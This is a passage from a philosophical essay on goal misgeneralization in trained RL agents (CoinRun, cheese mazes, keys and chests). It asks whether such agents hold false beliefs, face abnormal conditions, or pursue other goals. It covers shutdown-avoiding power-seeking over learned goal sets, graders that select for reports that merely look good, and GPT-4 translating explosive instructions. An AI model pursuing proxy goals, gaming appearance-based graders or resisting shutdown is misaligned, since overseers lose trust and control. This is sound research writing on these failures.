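When no level separates the goals, the gap is exactly zero, yet the trained agent still behaves in a definite way when researchers move the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this behavior depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some patterns more readily than others. An agent may learn a proxy because it uses simpler features than the intended goal. A proxy may also be denser, meaning that it gives more frequent signs of progress. The agent reaches the coin only once, at the end of a level, but every step to the right brings it closer to the end.

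The network's architecture can matter for similar reasons. A network that applies the same filter to every part of the screen can respond to a coin anywhere, while one with separate weights for each part may learn to respond only to coins on the right. Random starting weights could also make a network slightly more sensitive to tall vertical edges than to small yellow discs.

These factors can explain why an agent heads for the end, but they don't mean that training selected for reaching the end. An effect is selected for only if it explains why the states that produced it lasted while others did not. The coin-seeking and end-seeking policies would have earned the same rewards, so no difference in their effects explains why training arrived at one rather than the other. Similarly, the balls at the bottom of Sober's toy are green because the manufacturer made the small balls green, not because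 the holes sort by color.

Some training methods penalise large weights, which tends to favour simpler networks. This selects for small weights, not for reaching walls or coins. The tendency to move right lasted because it got the agent to coins. Simplicity explains why the agent learned this tendency instead of a coin detector, which would have worked just as well.

In the spirit of Lewis, one could say that the agent's goal is the simplest one that fits its training, but which goal is simplest depends on the terms used to describe it. "Get the coin" is simple for someone who knows what coins are, but "go right" may be much simpler for a network whose only input is a grid of pixel values.

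Another approach is to keep all the goals that fit. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as follows:

1. Take every situation s that the agent visited in training, and the action a that the trained agent would take there.
2. Consider a possible reward function, which need not be the one used in training.
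3. The function belongs to the set if, for every such pair, a is the action with the highest expected reward in s.

In the CoinRun example, the set includes reward functions that favor reaching the coin and others that favor reaching the end of the level. It also includes many stranger functions, because the definition allows almost any reward in situations the agent never visited. If ties between actions count, the set even includes a function that gives zero reward everywhere, since every action is then equally good.

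Krakovna and Kramar then assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it from this set at random. Suppose the agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Under some further assumptions, including that later rewards count for nearly as much as earlier ones, carrying on is the better choice for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, where n is the number of suitable states that the agent could reach and keep returning to. With nine such states, that is at least 90% of the goals. The result shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on which of these goals it learns, but it is doubtful that training picks at random. If simplicity and architecture influence which goal an agent learns, some goals in the set are far more likely than others.

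The set also does not distinguish the coin from the end of the level, because its definition mentions only what the trained agent does, not what caused the reward. In the CoinRun training history, only the cause of the reward distinguishes the two.

### What the reward mechanism checks

The causal reading favours the coin because the game's code checked for it. In CoinRun, the designers also wanted the agent to get the coin, but what the code checks for can differ from what the designers want. Suppose Langosco and colleagues had wanted an agent that collects coins, but had written code that rewarded reaching the right-hand end. The training runs and the finished weights could have been exactly the same. Yet on the causal reading, training would have selected for reaching the end, and getting coins would only have accompanied it.

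Something similar can happen when a grader scores a language model's reports by whether they look good. Suppose that during training all the good reports, and only those, looked good. A grader who could see the reports' true quality would then have given the same scores. But the actual grader would also have rewarded a bad report that looked good, so by Sober's standard, training selected for looking good.

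| Training | Intended goal | What triggers the reward | What training selected for, on the causal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touching the coin | Touching the coin | The intended goal |
| CoinRun with a reward for reaching the end | Touching the coin | Reaching the end | The proxy |
| Reports scored by appearance | Being good | Looking good | The proxy |

It therefore matters whether the reward mechanism measures the proxy. In CoinRun it did not, so the history of selection supports the designers' description of the agent's goal. When a grader does measure the proxy, the same theory supports a description that the designers would reject. The adversary that searches for regret would not correct this, because it uses the same scores, which show no regret for a model whose reports always look good.

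Unlike the colour of a ball, the quality of a report can affect the reward. A mathematical proof, for example, often looks right because each step follows from the one before. In such cases quality raises the reward by making the report look better, so training also selects for quality as a means to looking good. Moving right played the same role in CoinRun, where it was one way of getting to the coin.

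A defender of the intended goal might answer that the grader assesses appearance only as a way of assessing quality. Neander similarly said that the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to cows. But natural selection favoured that response to light because it was a way of responding to cows, whereas the grader's connection with quality comes from the developers' intentions. If those intentions can settle what the training selected for, they can do so in every row of the table, and examining the reward mechanism was unnecessary.

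### Whether content can come in degrees

Even in CoinRun, the causal reading leaves some questions open. The game's code has to identify the coin somehow, perhaps by a label in its list of objects. If a programmer attached that label to a gem, the code would reward touching the gem. We could say that training selected for touching the coin or for touching whatever has the label, since both descriptions fit how the code worked. The causal reading also still treats moving right as a means to an end, and it doesn't settle whether any internal state of the network represents that end.

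Some philosophers think that a theory of content can allow some indeterminacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman argued in 2021 that the indeterminacy in the frog's case is acceptable because it resembles vagueness, and because there are good reasons to think that it does not spread to human beliefs and desires. The word "bald" is useful even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Perhaps an agent's goal can similarly be the coin to some degree and the end of the level to some degree.

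Martínez doubts that vagueness explains the problem, because the rival contents would remain even if we replaced every vague word with a precise one. "Coin" and "right-hand end" are precise enough for anyone who plays the game. Borderline cases of baldness also lie close together, whereas the coin and the end of the level can be far apart.

It is also unclear what would determine the degrees. If we use how well each goal would have scored in training, both get 1 when the coin is always at the end of the level. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, the coin gets 1 and the end gets 0.986. These figures are almost equal, but an agent that runs past every coin it could have picked up is not pursuing the two goals almost equally. It would be more useful to measure how often the agent heads for each place when they are apart. But that measures how the agent is disposed to behave, and a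 theory that used it to determine the agent's goal would no longer be relying on what training selected for.

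## What goal misgeneralization experiments found

Researchers can find out which of two goals an agent pursues by training it where the goals coincide, then counting how often it goes to each when they are separated. Langosco and colleagues did this in 2022, and their CoinRun agent is still the standard example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring the coin and going to where the coin used to be. A further test by Langosco and colleagues suggests that this description is slightly wrong.

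### Past the coin and through the wall

An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end touched it slightly more often than this estimate, so the coin may have attracted them a little.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and gave exact rates. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A script that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent probably beat the script by avoiding monsters and lava, not by seeking coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

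Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. So it was not aiming for the wall or for the coin's usual place beside it.

On Neander's theory, the agent's guiding pattern has the content "wall there" only if the agent steers by the wall, and this test is evidence that it does not. On Millikan's theory, an agent that just moves right represents no destination. But the test does not rule out a planner whose goal is to get as far right as possible, since such a planner would also go through the wall.

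The critic is the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. On Pober's theory, this suggests that the system as a whole wanted to be at the wall, even though the part that chose its moves sent it straight through.

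Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the agent with a proprietary method called ACE. ACE compared training images with unrewarded images from 50 new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "get to the right" and "get the coin". After a person chose the coin, further training raised the agent's success rate to 71.70%. An agent that instead maximized the average of the two candidates got the coin in 65.42% of levels. The original rewards supported both candidates equally, so choosing between them required other information.

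### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues separated goals from proxies in three other games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Second maze | A yellow line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 runs) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

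In the first maze, varying the cheese's position over a larger region in training helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In the third game, opening a chest earned the reward and used up a key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displayed the keys it already had. It seems to have responded to anything that looked like a key. Neander could say that its detector was working correctly, while Millikan could say that it had mistaken a picture for a usable key, and the behaviour fits both accounts.

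Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found another explanation for the agent's apparent preference for colour over shape in the second maze. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by its red or green value. A red line has no green, so an agent that relies on green goes to the yellow gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

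The 100 agents in this test differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels, but some preferred the green line and others preferred the yellow gem. In a separate batch of 512 agents, which trained on a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

"Yellow" may therefore be the wrong description of what these networks detect. An informational theory could assign different contents to an agent that relies on red and one that relies on green. A theory based only on what caused the reward would assign both the same goal, because both earned their points by reaching a yellow line.

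### Two definitions

An agent that fails in a new setting may have the wrong goal, or it may just have stopped working. To distinguish these failures, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

p_agt is the probability of the system's path if the system is an agent. It is the sum, over all possible reward functions R, of the path's probability given R multiplied by η(R), how plausible R was beforehand. p_dev is the corresponding sum over devices, where a device d is a fixed way of behaving without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns low reward in the new setting and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

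Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a small grid where any square could be the goal. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

| Behaviour in the test | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

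They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. CoinRun would also be a difficult case in principle, because "move right and jump over things" is a simple device. The verdict could depend on how plausible one initially considers such devices. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition never specifies how low the reward has to be.

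Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. It has three conditions:

1. In the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, meaning that it could learn to perform it with much less tuning than a model starting from scratch.
2. The model's behaviour does not achieve the intended goal.
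3. Its behaviour does achieve some other goal, which it also achieved in training.

The first condition excludes models that have lost the ability to do what their designers wanted. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case where this matters, a gridworld agent whose policy is a decision tree that people can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve only that layout, and in tests it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but under both definitions it looks more like a capability failure.

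Shah and colleagues say that a model can meet their definition without internally representing a goal or having a "desire" to pursue it. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a reactive policy from a planner. It also doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may miss its goal because it is mistaken about its surroundings. A planner that wanted the coin but was wrong about where it was could meet all three of the definition's conditions.

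### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues did not design their best-known example to produce goal misgeneralization. In it, an agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains points for each correct visit and loses points for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone.

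In the test, Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, though it still got around obstacles competently. By contrast, when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one received its recent reward as part of its input, so it had evidence that it was losing points and probably wasn't choosing its moves to maximize reward. It may have wanted to follow its partner, or it may have wanted to visit the spheres in the right order and relied on its partner to know that order, since every partner it had met in training was right. As in Papineau's one equation with two unknowns, the agent's path alone doesn't determine which desire it had.

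Another example from Shah and colleagues has no sharp division between the right goal and the wrong one. An agent earns points for apples, loses them when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when they were useful.

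### How many separating levels training needs

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce a capable agent with the wrong goal if no training level distinguishes that goal from the right one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what happens when levels that distinguish the goals are rare. They compared ordinary training with regret-based methods, which store the levels where the agent's regret seems highest and train on them again. One of these methods, ACCEL, also creates new levels by randomly changing stored ones.

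The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of separating levels from zero to 10%, with an extra comparison at 100%. They then measured each agent's average score on 256 separating levels.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese | Top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese | Dish | About 1% |
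| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares of separating levels, ordinary training produced agents that scored poorly on the intended goal but well on the proxy. In the first world, every regret-based method still worked at 1%. ACCEL worked at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000, if it was given the best possible score for each level. In practice, a method usually has to estimate that score from the agent's past attempts. With such estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, where the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance. When training started with no separating levels, ACCEL could still succeed if its random changes created some.

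In the first world, only reaching the cheese earned a reward. On the causal reading of "selection for", training therefore selected for reaching the cheese whether separating levels made up 0.1% or 10% of the total. But the trained agents went to different places. A theory that relies on this reading therefore implies that some of them had a goal they hardly ever acted on.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied how such an agent changes during training. They used a version of the first grid world without inner walls and, in their main runs, put the cheese in a random place in 60% of levels. A typical agent went through three stages:

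1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top left corner, going through the cheese if that was on the way.
3. It went directly to the cheese.

The changes were abrupt. Each time, the agent's regret fell and a measure of its policy's complexity rose, from an average of 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Elliott and colleagues explain this with a theory of an idealized learner that weighs performance against simplicity. It switches to the more complex policy after about n runs, where

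n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

For example, if two policies differ by 203 in complexity and 0.1 in regret, the switch comes after about 20,000 runs. Elliott and colleagues observed stages that fit the formula's general prediction, but they have not shown that gradient descent follows the formula.

If training had stopped at the second stage, it would have produced an agent that sought the corner, even though the cheese was elsewhere in more than half the levels. That agent must also have detected the cheese somehow, because it chose routes through it, but its destination was still the corner.

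### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them to find another. They tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. The first 108 agents had never had to choose between two objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a single score. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

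Agents generally valued shape more than colour, and after retraining they still valued features from the first stage. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until the object's value reaches a target. The table gives a simplified example in which the target is 4 and the agent learns every feature equally fast.

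| Feature | After red crosses | After red, then black crosses | After black crosses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The retrained agent values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4, so it prefers the red cross even though only black crosses earned a reward in the second stage. It also values black less than an agent trained only on black crosses does, because it already valued crosses.

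The full model lets agents learn some features faster than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to have had a fairly small effect overall.

An agent's history can therefore help predict what it will pursue. But the prediction also depends on which features the network learns fastest, and the rewards didn't select for that. We can't tell from the agents' choices whether a network has a state that represents red crosses or just separate tendencies to approach red things and crosses.

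### Inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for such states in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so its choice was not simply random. It was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after controlling for path length.

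About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. Eleven of these channels had high activations at the cheese's location. To check whether these channels affected the network's choices, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the swap changed the move in 11%. Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at this layer often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese.

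This is good evidence for something like the hen's food call, a pattern that varies with a location and steers the agent there. In this case, Millikan's theory and Neander's both imply that the pattern means "cheese there", since the cheese both earned the reward and causes the pattern. But the pattern doesn't always determine where the agent goes. When Mini and colleagues used activations from a maze with cheese far from the top right, the agent tended to ignore that location, much as it often ignores real cheese there. The network can apparently register cheese without pursuing it. Moving the real cheese also steered the agent more effectively than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

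The evidence for a state that represents the corner is weaker. Mini and colleagues calculated how the network's activations changed when they extended a maze further up at the top right. Adding this difference to the activations made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. One might expect subtraction to have that effect if the network had stored the corner as a goal in these activations. A general tendency to move up and right could produce many of the same runs without such a goal.

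*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Simple classifiers could predict from the agent's activations which squares it would step on and which way it would push the boxes. A plan like this specifies a route but not what the route is for, so it is not yet a goal. But a similar plan in the CoinRun agent's network would be evidence that it does more than react to each picture.

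## Malfunction or faithful pursuit of another goal

In one of Armstrong and colleagues' test levels, the CoinRun agent ran to the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was visible to its left. People can agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about what went wrong, or whether anything went wrong by the agent's own standard.

### Three readings of one run

1. **False belief.** The agent wanted the coin but represented it as being at the right-hand end.
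2. **Abnormal conditions.** The agent's goal was to get the coin, and nothing in it was broken. But its way of getting coins worked only when they were at the right-hand end, and this one wasn't.
3. **Another goal.** The agent wanted to reach the right-hand end, and it succeeded.

Millikan's consumer-based theory supports the false-belief reading if some pattern in the network steers the agent to a location, because the pattern then means "coin there" when no coin is there. Papineau's theory can support the same reading for a planner. Langosco and colleagues come close to it in their introduction when they write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position.

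The abnormal-conditions reading fits Butlin's view best. He thinks an agent can have a goal without representing it, so a network that merely pushes right could have the goal of earning the reward for coins. Such a network would not misrepresent the coin's location, because it would not represent the location at all.

If the agent is a planner that searches for the right-hand end, Kingsbury's interpretation of Millikan supports the view that it is faithfully pursuing another goal. Dennett's method also supports this view if attributing a goal to the agent helps predict what it does.

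Dretske's sea bacteria raise the same three possibilities. A bacterium that follows a bar magnet to its death may have misrepresented where the oxygen-free mud is, correctly followed magnetic north, or been healthy but exposed to an unusual magnet.

### Malfunction and abnormal conditions

A thing can fail to perform its function because it is defective or because its surroundings lack something it needs. For example, a heart may fail to pump blood because it is diseased, but a healthy heart will also fail if it has no blood supply.

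Normal conditions are harder to define. Millikan argues that they depend on history. For mice, they are roughly the conditions that mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them survive. She rejects defining them as the conditions in which the thing works properly, because that would be circular. They also can't be average conditions, since the universe is on average nearly empty and close to absolute zero. Averaging over the places where members of a species live fails too. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in outer space, and the remaining mouse's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. Nor can normal conditions be the best conditions for mice, because those include a world without cats.

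By this standard, having the coin at the right-hand end was a normal condition for the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right, because we have to mention it to explain how moving right got the agent to coins in training. The test levels lack this condition, but the network has the same weights and works as it did in training. By contrast, the agent would be malfunctioning if, for example, a damaged file changed some weights and it began running into lava in ordinary training levels.

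Normal conditions in this sense can be rare. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. So even if only one level in a hundred after training had its coin at the end, having the coin there would still be the normal condition for moving right.

A belief can also be false when nothing has malfunctioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Dretske in which people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start ringing them. A householder who hears the bell and expects a visitor is wrong, but both the bell and the householder are working as they always have. The false-belief and abnormal-conditions readings can therefore both be true of one run. If the agent has no representation of where the coin is, the false-belief reading fails, because the agent has no belief about the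 location that could be false, but the abnormal-conditions reading can still be true.

Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, reports John Haugeland's objection that biological accounts of meaning leave no room for the distinction between malfunction and misrepresentation. Millikan's account seems to leave room for it. Unlike a defect in a detector, a false signal depends partly on the detector's surroundings, so a defective detector could give a true signal by luck.

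### A false belief in the textbook case

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, contrast goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently advances another goal in new situations, with capability misgeneralization, in which it acts incompetently. CoinRun is the standard example of a wrong goal, but on the false-belief reading it fits neither description, because the agent is competent and still pursuing the coin, but looking for it in the wrong place.

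Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. Knowing where the coin is seems closer to understanding the environment, so on the false-belief reading the agent's failure would be one of capability, although it does everything else well. Shah and colleagues' definition would still count the failure as goal misgeneralization, because the definition does not depend on what the agent represents.

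Ngo and colleagues explain why the division matters with the help of planners such as PlaNet, a program that chooses its moves using three learned models:

- q(s_t | o_≤t, a_<t) estimates the current situation s_t from what the program has observed and done so far.
- p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) predicts which situation an action will lead to.
- p(r_t | s_t) predicts the reward in a situation.

PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates its total reward. Better predictions about where actions lead should make a planner more capable. But if its reward model is systematically biased, they could also make goal misgeneralization worse, because the program would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

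Suppose a program like PlaNet runs past a coin. If it does so because it wrongly estimates that the coin is at the right-hand end, it has a false belief. If its estimate is correct but its reward model gives the right-hand end a high score with or without a coin, Ngo and colleagues would say that it has the wrong goal. But that score is also a prediction, and it is false, since no reward arrives. The program may want reward and have made another mistake about how to get it, or it may want whatever its reward model scores highly, which is a different goal. The equations are the same in both cases. It seems reasonable to ask whether anything corrects the scores when the reward fails to arrive. If nothing does, they work as a goal, even though engineers call them predictions.

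Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents show how a fault in detection can look like a preference. An agent's choice between a green line and a red one was correlated with its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. So an agent that relies on green may go to the gem because it can't detect the red line, not because it prefers colour to shape.

### Tests that could separate the readings

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as content to do something else, had the outcome been guaranteed that way too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were getting the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to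 get the money but not to destroy the car.

They apply this to CoinRun by considering what happens when researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent. The standard agent still carries on to the end of the level, so they conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for it to run there. An agent trained with coins in many places does change course, so it did intend to get the coin.

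This conclusion assumes that the agent understands the situation as the researchers do. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches the agent's own beliefs and aims if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. But an agent that doesn't recognize the coin in its new position could want the coin and still run past it.

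Several tests together would be more informative. The table shows the expected result of each test on each reading. The results for the abnormal-conditions reading are based on the assumption that the agent has only a tendency to push right.

| Test | False belief | Abnormal conditions | Another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the coin in plain view on the way | Stops for the coin if it recognizes it | Runs past | Runs past |
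| Block the way right, but leave a detour that starts to the left | Takes the detour | Keeps pushing right | Takes the detour |
| Let the agent learn about the new levels without reward | Goes to the coin | Keeps pushing right | Goes to the end, perhaps by a better route |
| Edit an internal state that tracks the coin | Goes to the edited location | Has no such state | Still goes to the end |

The CoinRun agent generally runs past visible coins, so the false-belief reading also needs the claim that it doesn't recognize them. *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i* suggests judging whether someone has identified a horse by what they go on to predict, such as how it will react to a carrot. We could apply the same test in CoinRun, where touching the coin ends the level. If a planner predicts that touching a coin in the middle of a level will end the level, it has recognized the coin,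 and if it then runs past, it probably doesn't want the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues' stuck agent provides some evidence about how agents respond to blocked routes. If it had expected a coin at the wall, it should have changed its plan when it found none, especially with the real coin in view. If it had only wanted to reach the wall, it had no reason to keep jumping once it got there. The jumping and the running through the permeable wall both make more sense as a tendency to move right. But a planner that wanted to get as far right as possible might also do both, so a useful further test would be whether the agent takes a detour that starts to the left.

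The learning test has to exclude reward, because enough reward for touching coins could turn almost any agent into a coin-seeker, whatever it wanted before. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent got no reward in the new levels, and it turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent got stuck. But a person had already chosen ACE's goal, so we can't infer from its success what the standard agent wanted. The test works best on a planner that can improve its world model while its goal stays fixed.

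Mini and colleagues ran the editing test on their maze network. They removed the cheese and, in one of the eleven channels that track it, raised the activation for a chosen square. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly to that square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The network was harder to steer to squares far from its usual path to the top right corner.

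An edit like this gives the network a false representation of cheese, and the agent often acts on it. Researchers can therefore deliberately produce the kind of error that the false-belief reading describes. That reading is less convincing for runs in which the same network apparently registered real cheese but the agent left it behind. To apply the reading to the CoinRun agent, researchers would first have to find a state that tracks the coin and affects where the agent goes. Such a state may not exist, since the agent so often ignores coins.

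### Whether the choice is verbal

A sceptic could say that "the agent thought the coin was there" and "the agent wanted to be there" describe the same run in two ways. Ward and colleagues discuss a case that seems to support this. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed.

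Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have made it weigh harmlessness more and helpfulness less. The first explanation is about GPT-4's beliefs and the second is about its goals, and both are consistent with its two replies.

But other evidence could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could ask GPT-4 what the text describes, or look for an internal representation of explosives while it translates. If GPT-4 had recognized the instructions and translated them anyway, the first explanation would be wrong. In CoinRun, researchers could change a planner's goal without changing its estimate of where the coin is, or the reverse. Correcting the estimate would send the agent to the coin if it had a false belief, but not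 if it was pursuing another goal, so the two readings differ in more than wording.

The sceptic has a better case when the agent is reactive. Suppose the wall triggers a pattern that steers the agent to the right. For Millikan, the pattern falsely represents a coin there, while for Neander it accurately represents a wall there. Both would expect the same behaviour in every level and after every edit, so no experiment on the finished network can settle their disagreement. An engineer who only wants to predict what the agent will do can ignore it.

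### What to repair

If the agent has a false belief, engineers could leave its goal alone and improve its perception or world model by training it on levels with coins in many places. Similarly, a maze agent that relies too much on green could learn to use red too.

If the agent fails because conditions are abnormal, engineers can either restrict it to levels like those it trained on or train it on a wider range. That range may not need to cover every case. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it then collected coins anywhere in the level.

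If the agent has another goal, engineers have to change that goal. Better information could make matters worse, for the reason Ngo and colleagues give. The opposite mistake is also harmful, since engineers who take a false belief for a wrong goal may replace a goal that was right. When they can't tell whether the belief or the goal is wrong, wider training with the correct reward is probably the best choice, because it can change beliefs, habits and goals alike. For the same reason, engineers couldn't tell from its success which of these had caused the problem.

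Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a failure of capability. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad situations. The danger they describe comes from the agent's competence, and it is the same on all three readings. Suppose a switch at the right-hand end floods the level. One agent falsely believes there is a coin beside the switch, another wants to reach the right-hand end, and a third just has a well-practised tendency to move right. All three get past the monsters and flood the level. But getting the agents to recognize where the coin really is would stop only the first.

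## Human desires and natural selection

Writers on AI risk often cite human evolution as a case of goal misgeneralization. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people want things like sex, sweet food and status, and many use contraception. In the comparison with CoinRun, reproduction corresponds to the coin and sex to the right-hand end of the level.

Teleosemantic theories were originally meant to explain human desires, so they have their own account of people who use contraception. On Papineau's version, these people are not misusing their desires, and the objects of their desires have not changed.

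### Why people don't aim at reproduction

In *Is Representation Rife?* Papineau asks why natural selection didn't give us a single desire for reproductive success and leave us to work out how to satisfy it. He answers that the best way to leave descendants is often hard to work out. Modern humans can sometimes work this out, but most of our evolutionary ancestors couldn't. Food, warmth and sex were easier goals, and in the past people who achieved them also tended to reproduce.

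Papineau describes this arrangement as one of several designs that selection could have produced. Insects have a different design, with many fixed routines that serve short-term needs but little ability to adjust them to new information. At the other extreme, he imagines hyper-intelligent, "super-rational" beings that have no short-term desires and always choose whatever their information indicates will pass on the most genes.

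People reason about means as the super-rational beings do, but they have different ends. Papineau cites our behaviour around chocolate as evidence. We keep eating it after we learn that it only makes us fat, which a super-rational being would not do. We can also work out that the new sweet shop around the corner will sell it, which an insect could not do.

A super-rational being might still use contraception, for example to delay a birth until it could feed the child. But it would have no reason to use contraception to have sex without children, because it would not want sex for its own sake.

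### What the desire for sex is for

Papineau accepts that the desire for sex has the function of producing conception and healthy offspring as well as sex, since selection would not have favoured the desire if sex had never led to offspring. He argues that the desire is nevertheless only for sex, because sex is its peculiar function, the effect whose absence shows that the desire and no other part has failed. If a couple have sex but don't conceive, their desire has still produced sex, and the fault may lie in their sperm or eggs. Papineau notes that if we instead treated the desire as part of a larger system for conceiving children, even a belief about a possible sexual partner would become a belief about a possible "co-conceiver".

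His own super-rational beings raise the same problem for this test as Nora's lost parcel did. If one of them is infertile, its desire has not malfunctioned, so the test would exclude offspring from that desire's content too, even though the desire is specifically for offspring. The test therefore can't explain how their desire differs from ours.

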